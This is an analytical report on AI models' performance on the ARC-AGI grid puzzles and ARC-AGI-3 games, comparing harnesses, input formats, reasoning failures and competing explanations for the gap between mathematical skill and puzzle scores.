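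For judging a harness, it helps to ask where the knowledge about a particular game comes from.

| What the harness provides | Example | Source of the knowledge about the game |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier reasoning | Provider Adapter harness | The model, during play |
| Files and a way to run code | Rodionov's description-only agent | The model, during play |
| A method of investigation | Schema | The model, by a method that the designers chose |
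| Hints about games of this type | The harness in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* | Partly the designers |
| Manuals or recorded solutions | The systems described below | Another model or a person |

The last row includes a program that the Foundation released to make this point, which scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made. Bedi (2026) provides a less extreme case. His agent with GPT-5.6 won all 183 public levels and wrote manuals for the games. Gemini 3.7 Flash then read the manuals and scored 96.42%. The smaller model could therefore learn from good instructions, but the first agent had already discovered most of the rules, and discovering them is what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test.

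Schema, in the middle of the table, is harder to judge. Writing down a rule and testing it is a general method that contains no information about any game, and a model that uses it well must already be able to form and check hypotheses. But nobody told the human testers to work that way. If a model checks its steps in mathematics but does so in a game only when prompted, it has the skill but hasn't transferred it by itself. One could reasonably call this a failure of transfer, though a prompt can largely fix it.

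The strongest models may no longer need the prompt. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. ARC Prize had expected models to absorb the best harness ideas. It points out that writing out intermediate steps also began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3, before OpenAI trained o1 to do it. Part of the apparent improvement in newer models may therefore come from techniques that harnesses used to supply.

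Companies that sell agent software now advertise very high scores. Strands Agents claims 99.95% and says its agent wrote 734 scripts over 25 games while keeping the history in an external log. NVIDIA says its AVO system raised Opus 5's score from a baseline of 30% to 100%. The 30% matches Opus 5's official score on the semi-private games, so if the 100% is for the public games, part of the increase comes from comparing scores on different sets of games.

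Memory and code tools don't guarantee a good result either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a May 2026 run of the agent OpenClaw that had both kinds of tool and scored only 5.2% on the public games. Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools lowered its scores, according to ARC Prize's account of the first milestone prize in the 2026 competition. Tufa Labs' lightweight harness won a prize even though it continuously deleted old messages, as the official harness had done. Unlike the official harness, it let the model write and run code, so the model had other ways to keep track of the game.

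### From a picture to a string of numbers

A language model usually receives an ARC grid as text. In ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Game Schema*, each cell is a whole number from 0 to 15. The test grid of the lone-cell puzzle, with its T-shape in colour 6 and its lone cell in colour 1, looks like this when its rows follow one another:

```
0 0 0 0 0   0 6 6 6 0   0 0 6 0 0   1 0 0 0 0
```

In the picture, the stem of the T touches the bar above it. In the string, the stem is four places from the nearest part of the bar but only three from the lone cell, which belongs to a different object. The model has to use the length of the rows to work out which cells touch. In a full frame of ARC-AGI-3, a cell and the one directly below it are 64 numbers apart.

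Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025; not the Hu who studied transfer to medicine and finance) measured how much a more picture-like representation can help in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* They trained a vision model with 18 million parameters on ARC puzzles alone, then adjusted it to each new puzzle by test-time training. A basic version solved 26.8% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Marking each cell's position by row and column, instead of by its place in a single line, raised this to 43.0%. Enlarging the grid and letting the model read it in small patches that could contain several colours raised the score to 45.4%. Training on shifted copies of the puzzles then raised it to 48.3%, and training on magnified copies raised it to 54.5%.

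Visual design choices doubled the score, with no mathematics or language in the training. A combination of several such models reached 60.4%. On ARC-AGI-2, the single model solved only 8.3% and the combination 11.1%, so a good representation of the grid helps only a little when puzzles combine rules. Because each version was trained separately, the experiment shows that the representation matters, but not what an existing language model would gain from a different input.

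Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, kept the model the same and tried to separate seeing from inferring. In the ordinary test, the model received all the pictures in a puzzle and had to solve it. In the two-stage test, it first described each picture in words without seeing the others, so that the descriptions couldn't reveal the common rule. It then solved the puzzle using the descriptions.

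| Test | Model | Ordinary test | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC: ARC-style puzzles on small grids | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO: find the concept that one group of drawings shares | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE: work out which objects activate a board | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

When the stronger GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 scored 82.5%, close to the 93% that GPT-4o scored by itself. The weaker model could evidently do most of the inference once it had an accurate description of the pictures. Wang and colleagues also read samples of failed answers and attribute about 80% of the failures to misperception.

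That share probably overstates how much perception alone held the models back. Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest mistake, so an answer that misread a shape and would also have missed the rule counts as a perception error. In their sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, perception errors fell from 39 to 24 with descriptions, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, and only 7 more puzzles were solved. About half of the improvement in perception therefore only exposed a reasoning problem. Even with its own descriptions, GPT-4o failed four fifths of the full set.

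The descriptions may also have included some of the reasoning. The prompts included instructions to look for objects, colours and shapes, and deciding that a group of cells forms one object is part of solving an ARC puzzle. The two-stage test also let the model write more before answering, which can help by itself.

GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 are old models and were tested on pictures, whereas the Foundation's tests normally supply numbers. The number format is no longer a serious obstacle for the strongest models of 2026. GPT-5.6 solved over 90% of both sets of grid puzzles. In Rodionov's study, it finished all the public games from frames made of text characters, though it could write code to find the objects. The Foundation had drawn a similar conclusion from the Duke test, because Opus 4.6 could hardly have scored 97.1% on a game if it couldn't read the frames.

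Smaller models' results may still depend on whether they get the puzzles as text or pictures. Tufa Labs used a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters that could work with either, and ARC Prize reports that the team credits its gains to this ability and to better base models. The team's report doesn't isolate the effect of pictures, so it is only weak evidence that the format still partly limits smaller models.

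### How much of the gap each factor explains

The gap can't be split into a separate share for each change, because different changes can recover the same points. GPT-5.6 went from 13.3% to finishing every public level when only its harness changed. In the Standard harness, the semi-private score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% when only the model changed. If each change were credited with all the points it recovered, the total would be larger than the gap.

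On ARC-AGI-3, giving a fixed model memory and a workspace made the largest difference to its score, and telling it which method to use made a much smaller one. GPT-5.4 could do much better with ordinary coding tools, so the launch scores below 1% are poor evidence that skill in mathematics had failed to carry over to the games. The improvement doesn't show that the skill had carried over either, because GPT-5.4 had also trained on code and many other things, and the coding set-up let it write small programs.

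This does little to explain o3's score of 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. A grid puzzle takes a single response, so no harness erased o3's reasoning halfway through. The number format may have lowered its score, but GPT-5.6 solved 92.5% of the same set 14 months later from the same kind of input, so most of the improvement must have come from the models.

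## What the models' reasoning shows about their failures and successes

ARC-AGI-3 runs leave a record of every move and often of what the model wrote before making it. A reader can use this record to try to tell whether a losing model missed the rules, misread the goal or lost track of its plan. In May 2026, when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%, ARC Prize examined 160 of their runs on the public games. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, and coding agents (Codex and Claude Code) compared the models' reasoning with that strategy. A person then checked the findings.

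### Noticing an effect without understanding the game

Both models could usually identify what a single action did. According to ARC Prize, their most common error was failing to work out from these observations how the whole game worked.

In the game cd82, for example, the player has to copy a small picture shown in the top left corner using a container of paint. One key turns the container, which determines which side gets painted, and another applies the paint. The player should therefore turn the container to the correct side and then apply the paint. Opus 4.7 had identified what the first key did by step 4 and had seen the second apply paint by step 6, but it never combined the two actions into this plan and scored 0% on the game.

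At step 23 of cn04, Opus found the correct technique, which was to rotate a shape and then place it. By step 60 it was trying to make whole shapes overlap and following a sign of progress that didn't exist.

Winning a level could reinforce a model's mistaken theory of the game. Opus played ka59 on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character, but the first level was easy enough that it still won in 37 actions. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus treated its earlier win as support for the theory and kept clicking on the targets.

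ARC Prize puts Opus's play on ar25 in the same category, but the problem there was that Opus had a good idea and didn't stick with it. Opus worked out by step 4 that movements were mirrored, and it won the first level. On the second level, it discovered at step 227 that the mirror's axis could move, but then started inventing rules about punching holes.

Forgetting may explain some of these failures. If the May harness discarded old frames and reasoning, as the July one did, Opus could no longer see the start of ar25 by step 227. Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for cd82, where the two discoveries came within a few moves of each other.

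The two models also failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 considered many theories and committed to none. On ar25, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then compared the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

This contrast is less certain than the individual errors. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the scored runs, so ARC Prize used separate runs with a set-up that encouraged the model to describe its interpretations. That set-up may have produced some of the long lists of theories. Also, a reader who knows the solution will easily spot it among a dozen guesses, even if the model had no good reason to prefer it.

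### Mistaking a new game for an old one

The models also confused the new games with ones they knew, including Tetris, Sokoban (a game about pushing crates) and Breakout, in which a ball bounces off a paddle to knock out bricks. In ls20, the symbol-matching game, GPT-5.5 wrote that "it could be more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top and a paddle", as quoted in The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The model then wasted moves testing this idea. In cd82, it mistook the paint for falling sand or for Flood-It, a game of filling areas with colour.

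This looks like negative transfer. Researchers would have to compare the model with one that was not trained on the older games to confirm it, because a model without those analogies might have produced no ideas.

The Decoder claims that a person who knew Breakout would almost never make this mistake. But people do make similar guesses. One player in Liu and colleagues' study thought of Mario's teleport pipes, then dropped the idea when it didn't work. People may differ from the models mainly in how quickly they abandon a bad analogy, although Liu and colleagues studied only players who went on to finish.

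### From pictures to equations

Later models described the games in more abstract terms. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 treated a game as objects and systems, whereas Opus 4.7 had treated it as pictures. Opus 4.8 succeeded on early levels but still pursued a wrong intermediate goal.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in July are harder to interpret, because the model lost its plan after every move and so could hardly follow a long one. OpenAI adds that dropping only the oldest messages kept the model's context nearly full much of the time, which can slightly impair performance. The model played much better once OpenAI changed the memory settings, so at least some of its apparent weakness at long plans came from the harness.

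Two weeks after GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections, The Decoder reports. ARC Prize hadn't seen this before. The model was the first to beat five of the public games, and it played four of those at or above human level.

The equation for reflection shows why this could help. If an object is in column x and a vertical mirror is in column m, the reflection is in column 2m − x. With the object in column 10 and the mirror in column 32, the reflection is in column 54. Moving the mirror one column to the right moves the reflection two columns to the right. A player who knows the equation can calculate where to put the mirror, while a player who has noticed only that "things move in reverse" has to experiment, and extra moves lower the score.

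GPT-6 Astra went further in September with its logical rules and invented shorthand, which it used to record the state of a game and plan moves, according to ARC Prize. An invented note in that spirit for cd82 might be:

```
K3: turn container
K5: paint the side it faces
Goal: canvas = picture (top left)
Plan: K3 until side matches, then K5
```

The last line is the plan that Opus 4.7 never formed. Short notes are especially useful in the Standard harness, so the shorthand may be partly a response to limited memory. Outsiders can't read the reasoning preserved in the Provider Adapter harness, so the notes explain less of Astra's success there.

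### Is this mathematical skill carried over?

Contest problems require choosing symbols, writing down how quantities depend on one another and calculating the next step. The models may have learned these habits in mathematics. Goudarzi and colleagues found that a shared method helps more than a shared topic, which makes this plausible, though they studied only transfer within mathematics.

But other kinds of training could produce the same notation. Programmers also name states and write rules for changing them, and all the leading models have trained on programming. Or a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games and reward it for winning, which would reinforce any notation that helped. ARC Prize notes that its games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, so they suit a model that writes exact rules, whatever training taught it to do so.

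The timing also suggests that skill in mathematics wasn't enough. AI systems reached olympiad standard about ten months before ARC Prize published its analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but ARC Prize didn't report a model using algebraic notation until Opus 5. Something else must have changed, such as the training on games, the amount of general training or the models' ability to recognise when mathematics applies.

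The replays of the public games are available, so anyone could start distinguishing between these explanations. A researcher could sort the games by whether their rules involve reflection, counting or similar mathematics, and by whether their mechanics are common in existing games. If skill in mathematics carried over, Opus 5 should have gained most over Opus 4.8 on the mathematical games, even when their mechanics were unusual. If practice on games was responsible, it should have gained most on games with common mechanics, whether or not they involved mathematics. Twenty-five games are probably too few for a firm answer, but a clear pattern would be informative.

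Another useful test would be to restrict a model's notes to ordinary sentences. If its score fell sharply, the notation would be helping it solve the game. If the score held up, the model may have solved the game by other means and used the notation only to record the result. To find out where the skill came from, researchers would still have to train one copy of a model on mathematics and another on games, then see which started to write equations in unfamiliar games.

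### Correct grids from unintended rules

Almost all these reports on play come from the organisation that makes the benchmark. On grid puzzles, researchers outside that organisation have checked systematically whether models find the rule the designer intended. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used ConceptARC, a collection of 480 fairly easy test grids based on 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked three models for the output grid and for the rule in words, then classified each rule by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong for the examples.

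One puzzle shows a row of colours, and the answer is the middle one. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the colours that appeared least often, sorted them by the numbers that label them and chose the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and happened to give the correct answer, but it would fail if someone relabelled the colours, because the numbers are arbitrary. If this is numerical skill carrying over to puzzles, the transfer is unhelpful.

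When OpenAI's o3 received the puzzles as text, it gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of its correct grids. The share was 30% with pictures, and about 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain, because Beger and colleagues couldn't classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct grids. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw only pictures, so they couldn't exploit the numbers that stand for colours in the text version.

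The results change again if we count intended rules across all grids, including incorrect grids. The table covers runs at medium effort with Python available, and the rule figures for text are calculated from the published breakdown.

| Model | Correct grids, text | Intended rules, text | Correct grids, pictures | Intended rules, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
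| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 58% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

With pictures, all three models found the intended rule for more puzzles than they solved, but with text, o3 and Gemini did the opposite. Beger and colleagues conclude that scores on text can substantially overestimate a model's ability. This doesn't hold for Claude, which found the intended rule for slightly more text puzzles than it solved. Claude found the rule as often as o3 did, although its score for correct grids was 20 points lower.

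The written rules are only indirect evidence of how the models worked. In over 90% of the cases examined, the rule matched the grid that the model drew, but the model could have found the grid in another way and written a rule to fit it afterwards. Classifying the rules also takes judgement, and pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of them. The models were inconsistent too. When the researchers ran 48 test grids three times, the rule fell into the same class every time in only a little over half the cases.

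These three models are from 2025, and some have since been far surpassed. In a small follow-up with the newer GPT-5.2, the researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and ?, which doesn't change the logic of the puzzles. GPT-5.2's score fell from 79% to 65% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores are averages over two runs at medium effort.

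Beger and colleagues take this as a sign that training on ARC tasks made the model overfit to the digits. That is plausible, but the model may simply read rows of punctuation less accurately. Shuffling the digits would be a better test of number-based shortcuts, because it would break them without making the input look unfamiliar. The model kept most of its ability after the change to symbols.

### Solving one grid and failing the next

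A model that has found a puzzle's correct rule should be able to apply it to many grids. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight open reasoning models, using 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

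The model often seems to have had a useful but incomplete idea of a puzzle's rule. If it had either applied each rule perfectly or failed completely, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles. If each grid had an independent 63% chance of success, it would have done so in about 1%. The actual result fits neither case. Drawing mistakes could also explain much of the shortfall from 63%, since a model that knows the rule but draws one grid in ten incorrectly would get all ten right only 35% of the time. Classifying written rules for these puzzles, as Beger and colleagues did, would help to separate partial rules from drawing mistakes.

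Results on the new puzzles also cast doubt on o3's apparent success at counting. On ConceptARC's counting puzzles, o3 solved 80% of the grids in text form, compared with 61% for people. Beger and colleagues point out that the output grids in these puzzles are often small and easy to produce. In Mondorf and colleagues' version, the solver has to draw the count as stripes on the original grid, and counting was Qwen3.5-27B's worst concept, at 33%. The two studies used different models, but the comparison suggests that o3's lead over people owed much to the simple answer format.

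Narrow practice can also make a model consistent. Mondorf and colleagues trained a vision model with 18 million parameters, of a type developed by Hu, Cy and colleagues, on examples from these puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved 18% of the test grids. With 24, it solved 77%, and it got all ten grids right in 58% of the puzzles, well ahead of every language model. A model can therefore apply rules reliably without any training in mathematics or language. The language models had only three examples, though, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of model is better at inferring rules.

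Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal state after it had read the three examples of each puzzle, and checked which puzzles produced similar states. If the states contained no information about the operation, a puzzle about recolouring objects would be closer to another recolouring puzzle than to one about moving objects half the time. At one middle layer, puzzles that shared an operation were closer 73% of the time. For puzzles that shared a concept, such as "inside and outside", the figure was 64.5%. When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, the 73% fell to 72%.

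Mondorf and colleagues conclude that models form abstractions of operations that hold across different puzzles, but caution that they haven't shown that the models use these abstractions to find their answers. The three-example version of the small vision model grouped puzzles by operation even more strongly, at 86%, but solved few of the grids. A model can therefore group puzzles this way without being trained in mathematics or being able to solve most of them.

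## The competing explanations and what each predicts

Researchers have offered at least five explanations for why models that excelled at mathematics did badly on each new puzzle set and then improved quickly. The low scores might reflect what the models had seen in training, how poorly they learn, which skills companies pay to train, or flaws in the tests. Or the scores might seem strange only because we judge difficulty by what people find easy. These explanations overlap, so each is useful mainly for the predictions that the others don't make.

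### Coverage and checkable answers

According to Chollet and colleagues, current methods can reliably automate a kind of task under two conditions. The base model's training text must contain enough of the relevant knowledge, which they call knowledge coverage, and the answers must be checkable. Contest mathematics and competitive programming meet both conditions. In 2025, an AI system got a perfect score at the ICPC, an international programming contest for university students.

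They also make the stronger claim that a model's reasoning is tied to its knowledge in a way that human reasoning isn't. A model can adapt to a task somewhat different from those it has seen, but only if it knows the broader field. On this view, mathematics training doesn't produce an all-purpose reasoner, and ARC-AGI-2 scores rose partly because ARC puzzles had become well represented in training data.

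Olympiad medals support the claim that coverage and checkable answers are enough, but they can't show that a model needs coverage. A better test of that is a task with checkable answers that the training text hardly covers. The Manufactoria model came close to this when it learned to write programs in a newly invented language. Someone who thinks coverage is necessary could reply that the training text still covered programming in other languages. That may be right, but nobody has a good measure of coverage, so supporters of this explanation can attribute any success to coverage and any failure to a lack of it.

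Chollet and colleagues made one forecast that can be checked against later results. In January 2026, they judged that reaching high accuracy on the grid puzzles was now mainly an engineering problem, while doing so cheaply still required new scientific ideas. The best ARC-AGI-2 score in their report was 54%, at $31 per puzzle. GPT-5.5 reached 85.0% three months later, as expected if engineering was the main obstacle. But in December, four competition teams passed 85% at no more than about 42 cents per puzzle. Faisal attributes the competition's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, both of which predate the forecast. Engineering may therefore have achieved more than Chollet and colleagues expected.

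### Weak learners

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads the company SSI, attributes more of the problem to how the models learn. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel said he expected the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and generate more.

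The comparison persuasively supports Chollet's earlier point that skill after heavy practice is weak evidence of general ability, but it doesn't show that practice fails to carry over to other tasks. The second student did well after little practice because of some ability they already had, which Sutskever calls the "it" factor. The first student's extra 9,900 hours needn't have made them any worse at other things, and may have helped.

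Sutskever supports this mostly with everyday experience of the models. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, and when told about the second, bring back the first. He also says that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model is trained on and knows much less, but understands it more deeply and wouldn't make the same mistakes. He considers the difference obvious and doesn't measure it.

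One possible cause is the way reinforcement learning assigns credit. According to a listener's paraphrase in *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy objects that training updates every step of an attempt, even steps that were wrong. GRPO works this way. If a model makes three blunders in a proof, corrects them and reaches the right result, training reinforces the blunders too. Sutskever expects developers to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through an attempt how well it is going. But he thinks they would mainly speed up training, since a model could learn the same things without them, only more slowly. Poor credit assignment therefore better explains why models need so much practice than why the practice wouldn't carry over.

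Sutskever also suggests, less seriously, that reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded. Maniparambil and colleagues' results fit this, because reinforcement learning on logic puzzles made their model hypothesise and backtrack much less in mathematics.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to reconcile with Sutskever's view. By September the model was getting through unfamiliar games in about half as many actions as the median human player, which a poor learner shouldn't be able to do. Sutskever could answer that Astra may also have succeeded through drilling, if OpenAI had trained it on thousands of similar games.

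### What companies choose to train

In *Verifiability*, Karpathy (2025) explains the models' uneven abilities by what they have been able to practise. He argues that a model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. Its ability at other tasks has to come from generalisation or imitation, and he thinks those tasks lag behind.

He lists "anything that looks like puzzles with correct answers" among the tasks that improve quickly. ARC puzzles have correct answers too, but ARC Prize reported a few weeks later that the best commercial model scored only 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Having checkable answers therefore can't fully explain why mathematics was ahead.

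In a talk the next year, Karpathy (2026, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*) added that companies also have to care about a task for models to become good at it. His main example is chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. Karpathy attributes the improvement to the large amount of chess data that OpenAI had added to the training text, though some people took it as a sign of general progress. He also mentions that leading models were still getting wrong the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Some models recommend walking, although the car has to get there. Models also used to miscount the letters in "strawberry", until developers fixed that.

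ARC's coloured grids have no commercial use, but a company may still spend money on them because a high score has publicity value. Chollet and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC scores with their models in 2025. Sutskever suspects that developers often take inspiration from benchmarks when they design training tasks, perhaps without meaning to. He thinks this could explain much of the models' unevenness if they also generalise poorly.

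In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel also says that a whole industry now builds exercises to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon be able to learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, human-level AI isn't close. A third possibility is that practice on enough different exercises teaches a model how to learn new ones, in which case the preparation would be a way of producing broad ability.

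OpenAI offers some evidence that its models can handle games they couldn't have practised. In a demonstration it cites, GPT-5.6, working in Codex, beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the game is a sequel to a popular one, so the win is better evidence of near transfer between games than of transfer from mathematics. It is also a single win chosen by the company, which makes it weak evidence of how often the model would succeed.

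The investment explanation is also very hard to refute. Its supporters can attribute any rise in a score to training for the test, and companies seldom publish enough to show otherwise. Opus 5 gained much less on Witness, a private test, than on ARC-AGI-3, but this is only weak evidence for the explanation.

### Ability that the test hides

OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6's low ARC-AGI-3 score largely to the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about perception in older models.

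Harnesses can help with grid puzzles too. Chollet and colleagues verified that Poetiq's software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold, so much of the improvement may come from more attempts. If a model solves a puzzle in 5% of attempts, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20, and testing each attempt on the example pairs can help identify the right one. In that sense, the model could already solve the puzzle, but too unreliably for a test that allows only two answers.

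The ARC Prize Foundation disputes part of this explanation. Its test with the Duke harness is a good argument against blaming perception, but it doesn't rule out memory or planning as causes. *ARC-AGI-3* also argues that a specialised harness may measure the intelligence of the people who designed it. This objection applies to a harness containing advice about the games, but much less to Rodionov's simplest agent.

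Alberto predicted in July that better scaffolding could raise a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8% to 50% without the model becoming smarter. He based this on ARC Prize's finding that GPT-5.6 usually understood how a game worked but failed to turn that into a long plan. In one game, for example, it worked out that it had to move one tile out of the way before moving another. Rodionov's results support the prediction on the public games, where GPT-5.6 finished every level in a coding set-up. On the semi-private games, Astra passed 50% in the Standard harness, so a better model could also reach 50% without better scaffolding.

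### A misleading yardstick

The gap may seem puzzling only because we expect the same tasks to be hard for people and machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Evolution has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how hard they are. Formal mathematics is recent, and most people find it difficult.

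Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, applies a similar idea to language models. He says evolution shaped human brains for the survival of a tribe, while training shapes models to imitate text, earn rewards on mathematics problems and win users' votes. If so, there's no reason to expect a model that can prove a theorem to find puzzles on coloured grids easy.

The lone-cell puzzle shows how much a small change can matter to people. The version on the right reorders the columns of the first example and reorders the answer in the same way.

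```
Original         Columns reordered

0 0 0 0 2        0 0 2 0 0
0 3 3 0 0        3 0 0 0 3
0 3 0 0 0        3 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0

becomes          becomes

0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0
0 2 2 0 0        2 0 0 0 2
0 2 0 0 0        2 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0
```

Without the L-shape, the puzzle is harder for people because it no longer contains the single object they would notice. It is no harder for a program that counts colours, because the same rule works in both versions: remove the colour that occurs once and give that colour to the remaining cells.

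Sutskever objects that evolution can't explain why people also learn mathematics and programming so reliably, since neither existed until recently. He takes this as a sign that people are better learners than AI models. The argument is strong for mathematics, but he accepts that evolution has probably helped people a great deal with vision and movement, and ARC puzzles rely on that sort of ability. By his own reasoning, part of people's advantage on the puzzles may come from evolution.

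The yardstick explanation can explain why nobody should have found the original gap surprising, but not why the gap on ARC-AGI-3 narrowed within months. For that to happen, the models or the way people tested them must have changed.

### Predictions and results

Most of these predictions are inferences from the explanations, because supporters of the explanations rarely stated them as tests. A "private variant" here means an unpublished puzzle or game that resembles known ones.

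| Explanation | New puzzle format | Training on mathematics alone | Same model, better harness | Private variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage and checkable answers | Low scores until similar material enters training. **Mixed** | Gains in well-covered fields, little on grids. **Held in small models** | Gains only where the model knows the field. **Untested** | Scores fall as variants become less familiar. **Some support** |
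| Weak learners | Low scores on each new format. **Held at launch** | Little transfer beyond similar tasks. **Mixed** | Only modest gains. **Failed on the public games** | Large drops when familiar rules combine in new ways. **Mixed** |
| Investment | Low scores until companies train for the format. **Mixed** | Little gain on tasks outside the training. **Failed for code and science** | No clear prediction | High scores only after similar training. **Can't be checked from outside** |
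| Hidden ability | Much better scores at launch in a good set-up. **Held on the public games** | No clear prediction | Large gains. **Held** | High scores in a good set-up. **Held for Astra** |
| Misleading yardstick | Models and people find different puzzles hard. **Untested** | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Changes that hardly matter to people can hurt models. **Some support** |
| **Main evidence** | ARC Prize measured 0.43% for GPT-5.5 in May, but Rodionov got at least 31% from the older GPT-5.4 in Codex | Cheng and colleagues found almost no gain on ARC-AGI-1, while Huan and colleagues found gains in code and science | OpenAI raised GPT-5.6's score from 13.3% to 38.3% with two settings | ARC Prize measured up to 99.9% for Astra on unpublished games, but Opus 5 gained far less on Witness |

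Low scores at launch do little to show which explanation is right, because most of the explanations predict low scores in the official set-up and the designers choose tasks that models still do badly.

GPT-5.4's results in Codex are more informative, because the model is older than most of the public games. Its scores are hard to explain if a model needs training on the particular games to do well. However, the Foundation had shown the format in its July 2025 preview, so OpenAI could have trained GPT-5.4 on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this domain-specific overfitting, which includes training on many synthetic lookalikes. This differs from task-specific overfitting, where a system has learned solutions to the actual games.

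Models improved in science and programming after mathematics training, which is evidence against any strong version of the claim that training helps only with the tasks it includes. Their lack of improvement on grid puzzles is closer to what the coverage explanation predicts, though the difficulty of the puzzles could also explain it.

Very high scores on public games are weak evidence of how well a system will handle unfamiliar ones. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a harness called Kepler, which scored 100 on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5. But those scores came from final replays after its developers had worked on the same games, whereas the official test measures performance on a first encounter. Rodionov similarly warns that his own results show only that his best agents have mastered the public set.

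Scores on unpublished games are stronger evidence, since a model can't easily have memorised the solutions. Astra's 99.9% is therefore hard to attribute to task-specific overfitting, but it could still reflect practice on similar games, broad learning ability or both.

Smaller changes to familiar puzzles have produced mixed results. GPT-5.2 kept most, but not all, of its ARC-AGI-1 score when symbols replaced the digits in the grids. This change wouldn't affect people who see the grid as coloured squares.

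### Which explanations can be true together

The coverage and investment explanations are largely compatible. Chollet and colleagues describe which tasks current methods can automate, and Karpathy describes which of those tasks companies choose. ARC Prize connects the two by saying that automation now depends on society's willingness to pay for people, computing and data. A field with good coverage and checkable answers that companies have neglected could show which explanation matters more. If a company's models were already strong there without special training, that would be evidence that coverage matters more than targeted investment.

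The investment explanation also depends on models generalising imperfectly. If training on one kind of task improved all others equally, it wouldn't matter much which tasks companies chose. But the models don't have to generalise as badly as Sutskever claims. Training on mathematics could improve a model's programming a great deal and its performance on grid puzzles only a little, and still leave it with the uneven abilities that Karpathy describes.

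The weak-learner and hidden-ability explanations disagree mainly about how much of a low score to attribute to the model. GPT-5.4's results with coding tools suggest that it could learn much better than its launch score indicated. But even with the tools, it scored far below the 100% that GPT-5.6 later reached on the same games, so the set-up wasn't the only problem.

The weak-learning and misleading-yardstick explanations differ on why people do better than models on unfamiliar puzzles. Researchers could test this by giving people and models both ordinary grids and grids with reordered columns, then measuring how many examples each group needs. If people lost most of their advantage on the reordered grids, that advantage must have depended largely on seeing objects. If they still needed far fewer examples than the models, that would support Sutskever's view that people are better learners.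 The models must not have trained on either kind of grid, because practice on ordinary ARC puzzles could hide the difference.

ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, could distinguish between several of the explanations if the Foundation tests models that developers finished before the format became public. A low score in the Standard harness and a high score with memory preserved would point to hidden ability. If both scores were low and then rose within months, a private test of similar skills would help show whether the gain came from practice on the format or from better learning.
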